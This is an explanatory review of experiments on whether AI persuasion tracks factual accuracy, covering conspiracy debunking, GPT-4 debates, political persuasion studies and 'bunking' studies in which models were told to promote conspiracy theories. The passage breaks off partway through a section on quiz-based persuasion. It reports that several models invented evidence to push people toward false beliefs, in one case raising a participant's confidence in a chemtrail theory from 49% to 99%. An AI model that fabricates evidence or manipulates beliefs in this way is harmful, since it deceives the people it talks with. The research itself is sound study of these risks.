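# Does AI Persuasion Track Factual Accuracy? What the Experiments Show

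## What did the first experiments on AI persuasion show about truth?

AI persuasion means using a large language model to change what a person believes. Large language models are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce and respond to written language. Since 2024, psychologists and political scientists have run experiments in which people talk with a model meant to change their minds, and the researchers measure how much their beliefs change. The models are good at persuading people, but it is harder to establish whether they succeed because they supply accurate evidence or would do just as well without it.

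The statements in an argument can be true even when its conclusion is false, and the reverse. Suppose a seller tries to convince a buyer that a used car is sound by saying that it has had one owner, has new tyres and passed its last inspection. All of this is true, but the seller does not mention that the engine block is cracked. A friend then tells the buyer to avoid the car because the manufacturer recalled that model two years ago. The friend is right that the buyer should avoid it, but has confused it with another model, and there was no recall. Claim accuracy is how far the individual statements in an argument are true, while the truth of the conclusion is whether the position they support is true. Fact-checking each of the seller's statements would measure claim accuracy but would not show whether the car is sound.

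### How the experiments work

Most of the experiments share one design. A participant reads a statement and rates how strongly they believe it, usually from 0 to 100. They then exchange a few written messages with a model instructed to argue for or against the statement, and rate it again afterwards. A randomly chosen control group chats with the model about something unrelated.

Ratings drift a little even when nobody argues, so researchers measure the persuasive effect as the difference, in points, between the changes in the two groups. If belief falls from 80 to 66 among people who heard the arguments and from 80 to 79 in the control group, the effect is 13 points. Some papers instead report the fall as a share of the starting level, so a drop from 80 to 66 becomes "about 18%". An average effect of 13 points could mean that everyone shifted slightly or that a few people changed their minds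 completely.

To measure claim accuracy, researchers pick out the statements that can be checked against outside sources. One example is "Jet fuel burns at a lower temperature than steel melts," which is true but popular with people who think the attacks of September 11, 2001 were an inside job. A professional fact-checker can look up each claim and mark it true, misleading or false. Later experiments produced far more claims than people could check, so researchers used a second language model with web search and had human fact-checkers review a sample of its verdicts. Both methods assess individual statements, so they don't account for what the AI left out.

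### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

Many psychologists regarded belief in conspiracy theories as nearly immune to evidence because they thought such beliefs satisfy a need for control or certainty. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected instead that earlier attempts to debunk these theories had failed because the rebuttals were too generic. Believers often know a lot about their theory, and different believers rely on different evidence, so a generic rebuttal doesn't address most of what any one of them has in mind.

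They therefore asked Americans to describe, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, condensed each answer into a sentence, which the participant rated from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"). The analysis excluded people who rated it below the midpoint. The model then received the person's reasons and rating, and an instruction to talk them out of the belief. The person and the model exchanged three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average. The control group talked with the model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats. All participants knew they were talking with an AI.

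In two experiments with 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory, discussing it with an AI model lowered their belief by about 20% of its starting level. Relative to the control group, the effect was 16.8 points in the first experiment and 12.3 in the second. In the first, 27.4% of the people who discussed their theory with the model ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Costello and colleagues followed up with those participants after ten days and two months and found no significant rebound. The effect was smaller, at 5.8 points, among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world.

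These figures have since needed correction. In 2026 the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern about the article. Phelan (2026) explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had found two problems: their analysis did not apply the screening rules as the article described, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's corrected data archive (September 2026) reduces the number of believers to 2,044 but still shows that belief fell by about 20% and that the drop lasted at least two months. The more precise estimates date from the 2024 article. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* (Retraction Watch, 2026), the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments, which is probably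 stronger evidence than any reanalysis of the same data.

The model's claims were also very accurate. A professional fact-checker rated all 128 claims in a set of example conversations, which covered the 11 main types of theory that participants raised, and found 127 true (99.2%), one misleading (0.8%) and none false. This is a small sample from well over a thousand debunking conversations. Even if the sample had been random, finding no false claims would be compatible with a real rate of false claims of about 2%. The topics also helped the model, because many participants picked old theories, most often about the Kennedy assassination, and a model can learn from decades of published rebuttals. Still, the check would have revealed a high rate of false claims.

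A few participants, perhaps two dozen people or 1.2% of cases, named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief rose by an estimated 6.5 points after the conversation, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52, too wide to show whether belief rose or fell. The change in their belief did differ from everyone else's by about 21 points, which was statistically significant. Average ratings cannot show, though, whether the model argued against the true beliefs and failed or conceded that they were true. With so few people as well, the difference is weak evidence that the model could only talk people out of false beliefs.

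### Whether the facts did the work

An AI model might persuade people through its politeness, attentiveness or long answers, as well as through facts. *Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025) compared eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people. It made little difference whether participants were told that the AI aimed to change their minds, whether its answers were concise, or whether it offered factual information with no other attempt to persuade. The persuasive effect vanished only when the model was told to persuade without presenting any counterevidence.

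That is good evidence that debunking needs counterevidence, but weaker evidence that the counterevidence must be accurate, because no version replaced the true facts with invented ones. A listener who cannot check a statistic during an eight-minute chat may respond the same way whether or not it is real.

The effect also holds for beliefs that should be especially hard to change with facts. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one such theory, for example that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. These beliefs are centuries old and bound up with prejudice. Some participants discussed their belief with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, others discussed working from home, and a third group read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, without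 arguments. The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points relative to the unrelated chat and by 9.3 points relative to the statement.

The comparison with the bare statement is useful because people in experiments sometimes give the answer they think the researchers want. The statement made that answer just as obvious but moved people far less. Rabb and colleagues found that the effect faded more than in the 2024 experiment, with about half of the immediate change still detectable a month later.

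Conspiracy theories spread fastest right after a shocking event, when facts are scarcest. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and of the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with a model lowered belief by 7.0 and 7.5 points compared with an unrelated chat, roughly half the effect for older theories. The conversations also lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a static list of the known facts, so the list alone had very little effect. In the Trump case, where almost nobody knew anything about the gunman, the model relied less on evidence and reasoning than it did with older theories. It spent more of its messages urging caution given the unknowns, asking questions and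 pointing people to credible sources. Evidence therefore seems to account for a large part of the effect, but conversations still persuade somewhat when evidence is thin, and the same facts persuade more in a conversation than in a list.

Researchers disagree about how much it matters who people think they are talking to. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking with an AI and others that they were talking with an expert. Belief fell by similar amounts in both groups, and the team concluded that the message itself persuaded people. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) tested theories about COVID-19. Belief fell by 7 points when participants knew the chatbot was an AI and by nearly twice as much when they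 thought it was a person, although the model had the same instructions in both cases.

Part of that gap may come from the analysis. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking with a human, and these people may also have been more likely to doubt the message. The excluded participants did not differ from the others in starting belief, age or education, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. If the gap is real, two conversations with much the same factual content can differ almost twofold in effect, so the facts alone cannot explain the effect.

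### Debating GPT-4

The other early landmark, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), compared GPT-4 with human debaters. In the study, 900 people in the United States each debated either another participant or GPT-4 in a short online debate with timed stages for opening, rebuttal and conclusion. In half of the debates, the opponent saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The topics were divided into three groups by how strongly people already felt about them. Combining these factors gave 12 conditions, with 50 debates in each. Participants rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5 before they knew which side they would argue, and again at the end.

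GPT-4 with personal data did best. Participants who debated it had 81.2% higher odds of ending up agreeing more with their opponent than participants in debates between two people (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Salvi and colleagues also express the same result as a win rate. When one side was more persuasive than the other, GPT-4 with personal data won 64.4% of the time. A simpler analysis gives it an advantage of 0.36 on the five-point scale, or about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

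Without the personal data, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as human debaters. Its odds of persuading were 21.9% higher, but the confidence interval ran from 16.2% lower to 77.3% higher. Seeing the data did not measurably help human debaters.

Because of a calculation error, the article originally stated that GPT-4 was also significantly more persuasive with personal data than without it. In their *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues give P = 0.07 for the comparison, which is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Later experiments have found that personalization adds little. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, participants tended to leave the debate leaning further towards the side they had just argued. Some of GPT-4's advantage over people may therefore come from avoiding that backlash.

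The experiment by Salvi and colleagues shows little about truth because a fact-checker could not look up the answers to its debate questions. According to their preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), participants had to be able to think of reasons for both sides quickly, without research. This rule excluded the question of whether human activity is primarily responsible for climate change, because answering it takes data. The remaining questions were ones such as whether the penny should stay in circulation, or whether scientists should use animals in research. The platform assigned sides at random, regardless of what participants thought beforehand, so GPT-4 argued for a proposition in some debates and against it in others. That would be a good test of whether true conclusions are easier to defend if somebody knew which conclusions were true.

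The article also does not report any check on the accuracy of the claims that GPT-4 and the human debaters made. Salvi and colleagues analysed the style of the debates and found that GPT-4 relied heavily on logical reasoning and factual knowledge, while people told more stories and appealed more to what they had in common with their opponent. But this kind of analysis measures how factual a text sounds, so an invented statistic would count the same as a real one.

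### What neither experiment could show

An AI can use accurate or inaccurate claims to argue for a true or false conclusion, which makes four combinations. Costello, Pennycook and Rand observed essentially one of them, accurate claims for a true conclusion, because nearly everyone in their experiments held a belief that was false or at least unsupported. Persuasion and truth therefore went together by design. Costello, Pennycook and Rand had no inaccurate arguments to compare, so they could not determine whether accuracy made the model more persuasive, less persuasive or neither. Salvi and colleagues varied which side GPT-4 argued, but not whether that side was true.

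Costello and colleagues identified whether AI persuasion works equally well for true and false content as a key open question. They raised the possibility that lies make for more compelling arguments, in which case a model with looser safeguards could out-persuade GPT-4. To find out, researchers had to go beyond debunking, pushing models to be as persuasive as possible and counting the errors that came with it. They also had to instruct a model to argue for conspiracy theories, as Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*.

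## Does making an AI more persuasive make it less accurate?

Most of the methods that made AI models more persuasive in 2025 also made them less accurate, although the false claims themselves do not seem to have done the persuading. The main evidence comes from three experiments in which British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once. (The article at first called all 76,977 "participants", and *Science* corrected the wording in February 2026.)

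The conversations covered 707 political opinions on subjects such as healthcare, immigration and housing, balanced between left-wing and right-wing positions. They lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by 9.4 points relative to a control group. Because these were questions of policy, the team could check whether the claims were accurate but not whether the conclusions were true.

### What made the models more persuasive

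Hackenburg and colleagues varied the size of the model, its post-training, its prompt and how much it knew about the participant.

They measured a model's size by the amount of computation used to train it. Each tenfold increase in computation was associated with a persuasive effect about 1.6 points larger. Among commercial models, which companies post-train in their own undisclosed ways, size was a poor predictor of persuasiveness. OpenAI's August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o were apparently the same size, yet the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, a larger gain than the team predicted from a hundredfold increase in computation.

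The most successful form of post-training used a reward model, which scored possible replies by their predicted effect on the listener's opinion. The team trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations. At every turn the persuading model produced at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score. This added 2.32 points to the 7.3-point persuasive effect of Meta's open Llama models, and made the smaller Llama model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points. The team also fine-tuned the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, but found no significant gain.

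Personalization added 0.43 points, far less than the early debates by Salvi and colleagues had suggested.

The team tested eight prompts. The basic one told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Others told it to use stories, to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to draw out the participant's views before arguing, which political campaigners call deep canvassing. The most effective prompt, which told the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt.

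### Persuasion by volume of facts

To see why the facts-and-evidence prompt worked so well, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify 466,769 fact-checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. They call the number of these claims per conversation "information density." Prompts that produced denser conversations also persuaded more people, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

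The correlation between density and persuasion across prompts was 0.77, but it was calculated from averages for only eight prompts. Its 95% interval was therefore wide, from 0.09 to 0.99, so the correlation could be anywhere from very weak to almost perfect. (The July 2025 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues gives 0.76, with an equally wide interval.) Because the team assigned prompts at random, the experiment is good evidence that asking for facts makes a model more persuasive. It is weaker evidence that the number of claims is the reason, since a model that has to cite evidence probably also builds its arguments differently.

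### The cost in accuracy

A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 to 100, and the team counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, but the share varied widely. The share was 13 percentage points lower for GPT-4.5, one of the most persuasive models, than for GPT-3.5, which is more than two years older. The table shows how the main changes affected persuasion and accuracy in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

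| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts-and-evidence prompt instead of another prompt, GPT-4o (March 2025) | +3.5 | −16 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model, Llama models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Ten times more training computation, models with identical post-training | +1.8 | +5.0 |
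| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, Llama models | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Instruction to fabricate, largest Llama model | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The most persuasive prompt, which instructed models to use facts and evidence, also caused the largest drop in accuracy. With this prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The older GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only about 5 percentage points with the same prompt, and its persuasiveness also increased less.

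To estimate how persuasive an AI could be if someone combined every method, the team used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 points. They contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30.0% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% in the average conversation. Multiplying these figures gives about 6.8 false claims and 15.8 accurate ones per conversation, compared with 0.9 and 4.7 in the average conversation. (The preprint's figures, 22.1 claims and 29.7%, give 6.6 false and 15.5 accurate.) The team did not measure which of these claims people remembered or believed afterwards.

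### Whether falsehood persuades

Two explanations would fit this pattern. Invented facts might be more convincing than real ones because a model can tailor them to its argument, in which case any method that rewards persuasion also rewards invention. Or a model that has to produce many claims might make more mistakes, with the mistakes adding nothing to its persuasiveness.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested this directly by telling the largest Llama model to use fabricated information. The model became no more persuasive, but its accuracy also fell by only 2.5 percentage points compared with the ordinary facts-and-evidence prompt, so it barely followed the instruction. An experiment in which the model invented most of its claims would be much more informative.

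A comparison across all the conditions is stronger evidence. After adjusting for the total number of claims, the team never found that conditions with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive, and in two of the four sets of conversations they were significantly less persuasive. In the third experiment, each accurate claim was associated with 0.31 points of extra persuasion, and each inaccurate claim with only about 0.01. However, this analysis compares whole conditions, and models that make many errors may also argue badly in other ways.

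Individual models show the same pattern. Under the facts-and-evidence prompt, GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 GPT-4o both moved opinion by about 15.5 points, although 72% of GPT-4.5's claims were accurate and only 62% of GPT-4o's. xAI's Grok-3 made the most claims of any model in that experiment and was the least accurate. It made about 24 more claims per conversation than the August 2024 GPT-4o, and the percentage that were accurate was about 40 points lower. Yet it moved opinion by only 11.8 points, compared with 10.4 for the older GPT-4o. If the number of claims were all that mattered, Grok-3 would have been the most persuasive model.

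So false claims seem to be a by-product of asking for more information. One plausible explanation is that a model runs out of well-documented facts about a topic such as British housing policy and fills the remaining space with claims that merely sound right.

More persuasive models are not always less accurate. Among models that the team post-trained identically, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations raised accuracy by almost 5 percentage points without reducing persuasion. The trade-off therefore depends on how developers make a model persuasive. Still, the methods that most increased the persuasiveness of the best commercial models of early 2025 also reduced accuracy the most, and someone who cared only about persuasion would have chosen them.

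### How reliable the checking was

All of these accuracy figures depend on one language model judging the messages of others. To check its ratings, Hackenburg and colleagues hired two professional fact-checkers to rate 198 messages. The model's accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with the average of the two fact-checkers' scores. The fact-checkers' scores correlated with each other at only 0.67, so the model's agreement with them was about as high as could be expected.

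But the sample came only from the August 2024 GPT-4o, one of the most accurate models. Nobody validated the checker on Grok-3 or GPT-4.5, where errors were most common. A high correlation shows that the checker ranked messages much as people did, but its percentages could still be wrong. If it tended to mark down claims it could not find a source for, it would have exaggerated the errors in dense conversations, which probably contain more obscure claims. The direction of the trade-off is therefore more certain than its size.

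### Candidates in three elections

A second large set of experiments removed facts instead of adding more. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), models argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election or the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Participants rated their preference between the two candidates on a scale from 0 to 100.

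In the United States, people who talked with an AI supporting Kamala Harris ended 2.9 points closer to her than people whose AI supported Donald Trump. The equivalent gap was 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. These figures compare two AIs arguing for opposing candidates, so they overstate the effect of either AI alone.

Some of the Canadian and Polish participants talked with an AI instructed to avoid specific facts. For these participants, the gap between the two sides shrank to about 4.2 points in Canada and 2.2 in Poland. But the Canadian prompt also left out the ordinary prompt's instructions to use compelling arguments and counter objections, and in both countries the AI offered fewer rebuttals as well as less evidence. The result shows that specific, reasoned argument persuades people better than general praise and metaphors, but not how much of the difference came from facts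 alone.

Barring the AI from using facts did not make it more accurate either. In Canada, its accuracy score fell by 4.7 points out of 100, and in Poland it did not change significantly. The Canadian AI also became less persuasive, so this is another case in which persuasion and accuracy did not trade off.

In all three countries, the AI made less accurate statements when it supported the right-wing candidate. Its average accuracy score was lower by 22.5 points in the United States, 6.3 in Poland and between 2 and 3 in Canada. Lin and colleagues had prompted the AI to take a "fact-based" approach in the United States and Canada. They also had 12 other models reply to opening messages from 400 of the American participants, and statements for Trump were again less accurate.

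Part of the American difference may come from the scoring. The checking model, made by the search company Perplexity, rated whole passages and penalized bias as well as error. It gave 0 out of 100 to a passage praising Harris's transparency, partly because the passage was subjective, and it faulted a passage on Trump's education policies for leaving out the drawbacks. A difference of 22.5 points therefore does not mean 22.5% more false claims. Lin and colleagues checked for political bias by showing 80 of the verdicts to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans, who on average agreed with every one. This is reassuring, but the raters saw each verdict before judging it, and having them rate the passages without seeing the verdicts would have been a harder test.

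The less accurate AI gained no visible advantage. The share of people intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points among those who talked with the pro-Harris AI, and the share intending to vote for Trump rose by 1.4 points among those who talked with the pro-Trump AI. In a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs, the AI's statements had a median accuracy score of 90, with no significant difference between the two sides. Among people without extreme views on the subject, those who heard the case for legalization ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those who heard the case against. People probably had weaker opinions about psychedelics than about Trump, but the AI changed their views substantially without making many false claims.

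### How other researchers read the results

The experiments support the worry that an AI can make many false claims and still be very persuasive. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (2025), a commentary for *Science*, the political scientist Lisa Argyle went further, writing that false information had persuaded people just as well as true information in both sets of experiments. The data do not support this, because neither team randomly varied whether individual claims were true, and the adjusted comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that inaccurate claims were less persuasive. Argyle also judged AI a very good but probably not superhuman persuader, a view that *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since challenged.

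Vargiu and Nai (2025) write in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that persuasion and accuracy seem to trade off. This fits the results for the best commercial models well, but not the results for larger models or for fine-tuning. Vargiu and Nai also suggest that the models argue less accurately for right-wing candidates because of gaps in what the models know. If so, telling the models to stick to the facts would do little to help, because a model cannot supply accurate evidence that it has not learned.

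In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Tom Stafford (2025) welcomed the findings because evidence had worked better than the techniques psychologists usually recommend, which suggests that people respond to reasons. He compared the models' errors to "bullshit" in the philosophical sense, meaning speech produced without regard for its truth. He thought such errors should eventually limit a model's influence because people will stop trusting a source that keeps making things up. A month after the first British experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, and Vargiu and Nai put the equivalent figure for the experiments by Lin and colleagues at about a third. But neither team measured whether the model could still persuade people after showing them which of its claims were false, so Stafford's prediction remains untested.

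## Is AI better at arguing for what is true than for what is false?

An AI model that is free to make things up can persuade people of false conclusions about as well as true ones. If it has to stick to accurate claims, it is much more persuasive when arguing for true conclusions than for false ones. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on conspiracy theories and quiz questions, which, unlike opinions about housing or immigration, usually have answers that researchers can check.

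### Two expectations

A truth advantage would mean that the same AI changes people's minds more when it argues for a true conclusion than for a false one. One reason to expect this is that true conclusions usually have more and better evidence behind them. Someone arguing that astronauts landed on the Moon can point to the rocks they brought back and the reflectors they left there, while someone arguing the opposite has to explain that evidence away. If people can also tell strong arguments from weak ones, AI that makes all kinds of arguments easier to produce should lead more people to true conclusions, because they would find the stronger arguments more persuasive.

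But a speaker who is willing to invent evidence can tailor it to the listener, while an honest speaker can use only the evidence that exists, which may be technical or inconclusive.

Earlier results do not settle this question. The debunking in *Just the facts* needed evidence, but no version of the conversation used invented evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to fabricate, but it barely did so. Debunking also worked on unfolding events, though Costello and colleagues point out that there was no large body of corrective evidence about them. Such a body of evidence may therefore help without being essential.

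### Arguing both sides of the same theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this question directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, a revised version of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. In four studies, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI model. The model argued against the theory with a random half of participants and in favour of it (which the researchers call "bunking") with the other half.

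The team accepted only participants who rated their theory between 25 and 75 on the scale from 0 to 100, because unsure people can move in either direction. The 2024 debunking experiments had recruited believers, who have little room to become more convinced. The team could have debunked theories with believers and promoted them to sceptics, but these groups differ psychologically in many ways, so a difference in effect might have come from the people instead of the arguments.

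There was no control group, because earlier experiments had found that belief hardly changes when people chat with an AI about something else. Effects were measured as changes from each person's initial belief. An automated check against web sources classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so the debunking AI was nearly always arguing for the true conclusion.

Study 1 used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without safeguards. The model raised belief by 13.6 points when it promoted a theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it debunked one. The difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 point in favour of debunking to 4 points in favour of promoting. If arguing for the truth had an advantage in changing average belief, it was small.

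Study 2 used the standard GPT-4o, and OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference. The model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, raising belief by 11.9 points. When debunking, it lowered belief by 12.9 points. One participant was 49% confident at the start that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and 99% confident after GPT-4o supplied several pieces of fabricated evidence.

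In both studies, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence for either side, but it did so mostly for the false one. An automated fact-checker rated 22.8% of the standard model's claims false when it promoted theories, compared with 4.5% when it debunked them. Part of this gap exists because the count includes statements of the theory itself. Even so, the model needed few falsehoods to argue for the truth, and the many it used when promoting the theories did not put listeners off.

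### Holding the model to accurate claims

In Study 3, Costello and colleagues no longer allowed invented claims and told the standard GPT-4o to always use accurate and truthful arguments. Under this instruction, debunking still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but bunking raised it by only 4.6. The share of false claims in bunking conversations fell to 5.9%.

The smaller bunking effect had two causes. First, in 14.8% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it did not try to. Often it started laying out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and these conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. Second, accurate arguments were less persuasive. When the model argued for the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard model's, or a little under 8 points. The paper attributes the drop largely to the first cause, but these figures suggest the weaker arguments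 account for slightly more than half of it.

The number of claims does not explain the difference. Conversations averaged 12.0 substantive, checkable claims in Study 3 and 12.6 in Study 2. Information density, which strongly predicted persuasion in the British political experiments, therefore hardly changed, while the effect of bunking fell by more than half. Still, the new instruction may also have made the model's tone more cautious, so the loss of false evidence may not be the only reason its arguments became weaker.

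Study 3 also used a separately recruited sample, which was on average about eleven years younger than Study 2's. This probably matters little, because age did not predict how easily people changed their minds and the debunking effect was about the same in both studies. Comparing bunking with debunking within Study 3 avoids the problem. When the team left out conversations in which the model would not argue for the theory, bunking was still 3.1 points less effective than debunking, and the confidence interval only just excluded zero. The team labelled this analysis exploratory, so it is fairly weak evidence that true conclusions are easier to defend when both sides have to be accurate.

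### Misleading people with true statements

The truth constraint did not eliminate bunking, because a model can make a false conclusion look plausible with claims that are individually true, a tactic psychologists call paltering. It can select suggestive facts, leave out the context that explains them, or put two facts side by side so that the listener infers a connection.

A true claim can mislead people when they lack a relevant fact. Steel loses much of its strength well below its melting point, so a building can collapse without any of its steel melting. To someone who doesn't know this, the fact that jet fuel burns at a lower temperature than steel melts seems to suggest that fire could not have brought down the World Trade Center.

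To see how much bunking relied on falsehoods, Costello and colleagues looked at the quarter of bunking conversations with the highest average accuracy in each study. Belief rose by 10.7 points in Study 1 and 11.5 in Study 2, close to the averages for all bunking conversations. In Study 3 it rose by 5.1. The team did not assign accuracy at random within each study, so the most accurate conversations may have concerned theories that are easier to defend. The results still show that an AI can move people towards a conspiracy theory without relying on many false claims.

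If highly accurate conversations in Study 2 persuaded people as much as the others did, it is not clear why the truth constraint, an instruction to be accurate, weakened bunking so much. The instruction may have done more than remove false claims. A model told to be accurate may also add missing context or admit that the evidence is weak, which would make it less persuasive without changing the fact-checker's score much.

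### Differences between newer models

Study 4 tested four leading models of the time, each with its developer's usual safeguards and with permission to invent evidence. Three of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4, persuaded people in both directions. The table compares them with the versions of GPT-4o that Costello and colleagues used in the first three studies.

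| Model | Rise in belief when bunking (points) | Fall in belief when debunking (points) | False claims when bunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with truth constraint | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

Claude was better at bunking and Gemini at debunking, but averaged across the three newer models, the two effects were almost identical, at about 20 points each. Making a larger share of false claims did not clearly help a model raise belief. Claude made the smallest share of the three and raised belief the most, while Gemini made the largest share and raised it the least. But three models are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in much besides how often they make false claims.

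OpenAI's GPT-5.2, by contrast, tried to promote the theory in only 21.4% of the conversations where it was instructed to do so. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused outright in 15.6%. As a result, belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince, and only 3.6% of its claims in these conversations were false. A capable model can evidently favour the truth without the user telling it to, but the other three did not. Capability is therefore not enough, and the behaviour depends on what the developer has trained the model to do.

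### Where the truth did better

Several measures of persuasion other than average belief favour true conclusions. In Study 1, 16% of the debunking group moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of the bunking group. Since the averages were similar, bunking must have produced more of the small changes. It left many people thinking their theory might have something to it, while debunking led a smaller number to largely abandon theirs. Study 4 showed the same pattern. Part of the gap may come from the scale, because the average participant in Study 1 started at about 55 and had more room to fall than to rise.

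Corrections more than reversed the average increase in belief. After each bunking conversation, participants read that the AI might have used false information, then talked with a fresh copy of GPT-4o that rebutted the false claims one by one. In Study 1, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the bunking conversation. In Study 2, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level. The participant who had become 99% confident about the aircraft finished at 10%.

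The correction was a debunking conversation, which explains how belief could fall below its starting level. It may not have undone all the damage, since people in Study 1 who talked only with the debunking AI ended about 12 points below their starting level. The correction also came within minutes and included an admission that the AI had probably misled participants. Outside an experiment, people who have talked with a dishonest chatbot will seldom get such a quick correction or such an admission.

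Study 4 is more informative because everyone in it received a correction, including the people who had talked with a debunking AI. The corrections reversed the effect of bunking but preserved the effect of debunking. This gives the truth an advantage, but only if somebody checks the claims afterwards.

The asymmetry was largest in what people would say in public. Participants in Study 4 wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. After bunking by Claude or Grok, the proportion who would post in favour rose by less than 9 points, which was not quite statistically significant. There was no clear change after bunking by Gemini. Among conversations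 in which the model followed its instructions, debunking shifted the posts about three times as much as bunking did.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe, since spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. This fits their finding that the gap was just as large among people whose belief had not moved towards the AI's position. However, nobody in the study published anything, and people may be more careful in a survey than on their own accounts.

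It is unclear whether people think less of an AI that misleads them. In Studies 1 and 2, participants rated the bunking AI as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger and more informative. Their trust in AI also rose more after bunking than after debunking, though in Study 2 this difference was only marginally significant. But when the team pooled the conversations from all four studies in which the model followed its instructions, the debunking AI received better ratings, by 0.23 standard deviations, and slightly more trust. For both results to hold, participants in the later studies must have strongly preferred the debunking AI.

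Conspiracy theories may also be easier to argue for than most falsehoods. Their supporters have spent decades collecting suggestive facts and answering objections, and language models are trained on much of this material. An AI might be less persuasive when arguing for a false claim that nobody has defended before.

### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

Quiz questions avoid this problem, because few people have a stake in the wrong answer. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to answer ten two-option questions while chatting with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The quiz-takers knew only that their partner might be a human or an AI and might or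 might not be helpful.

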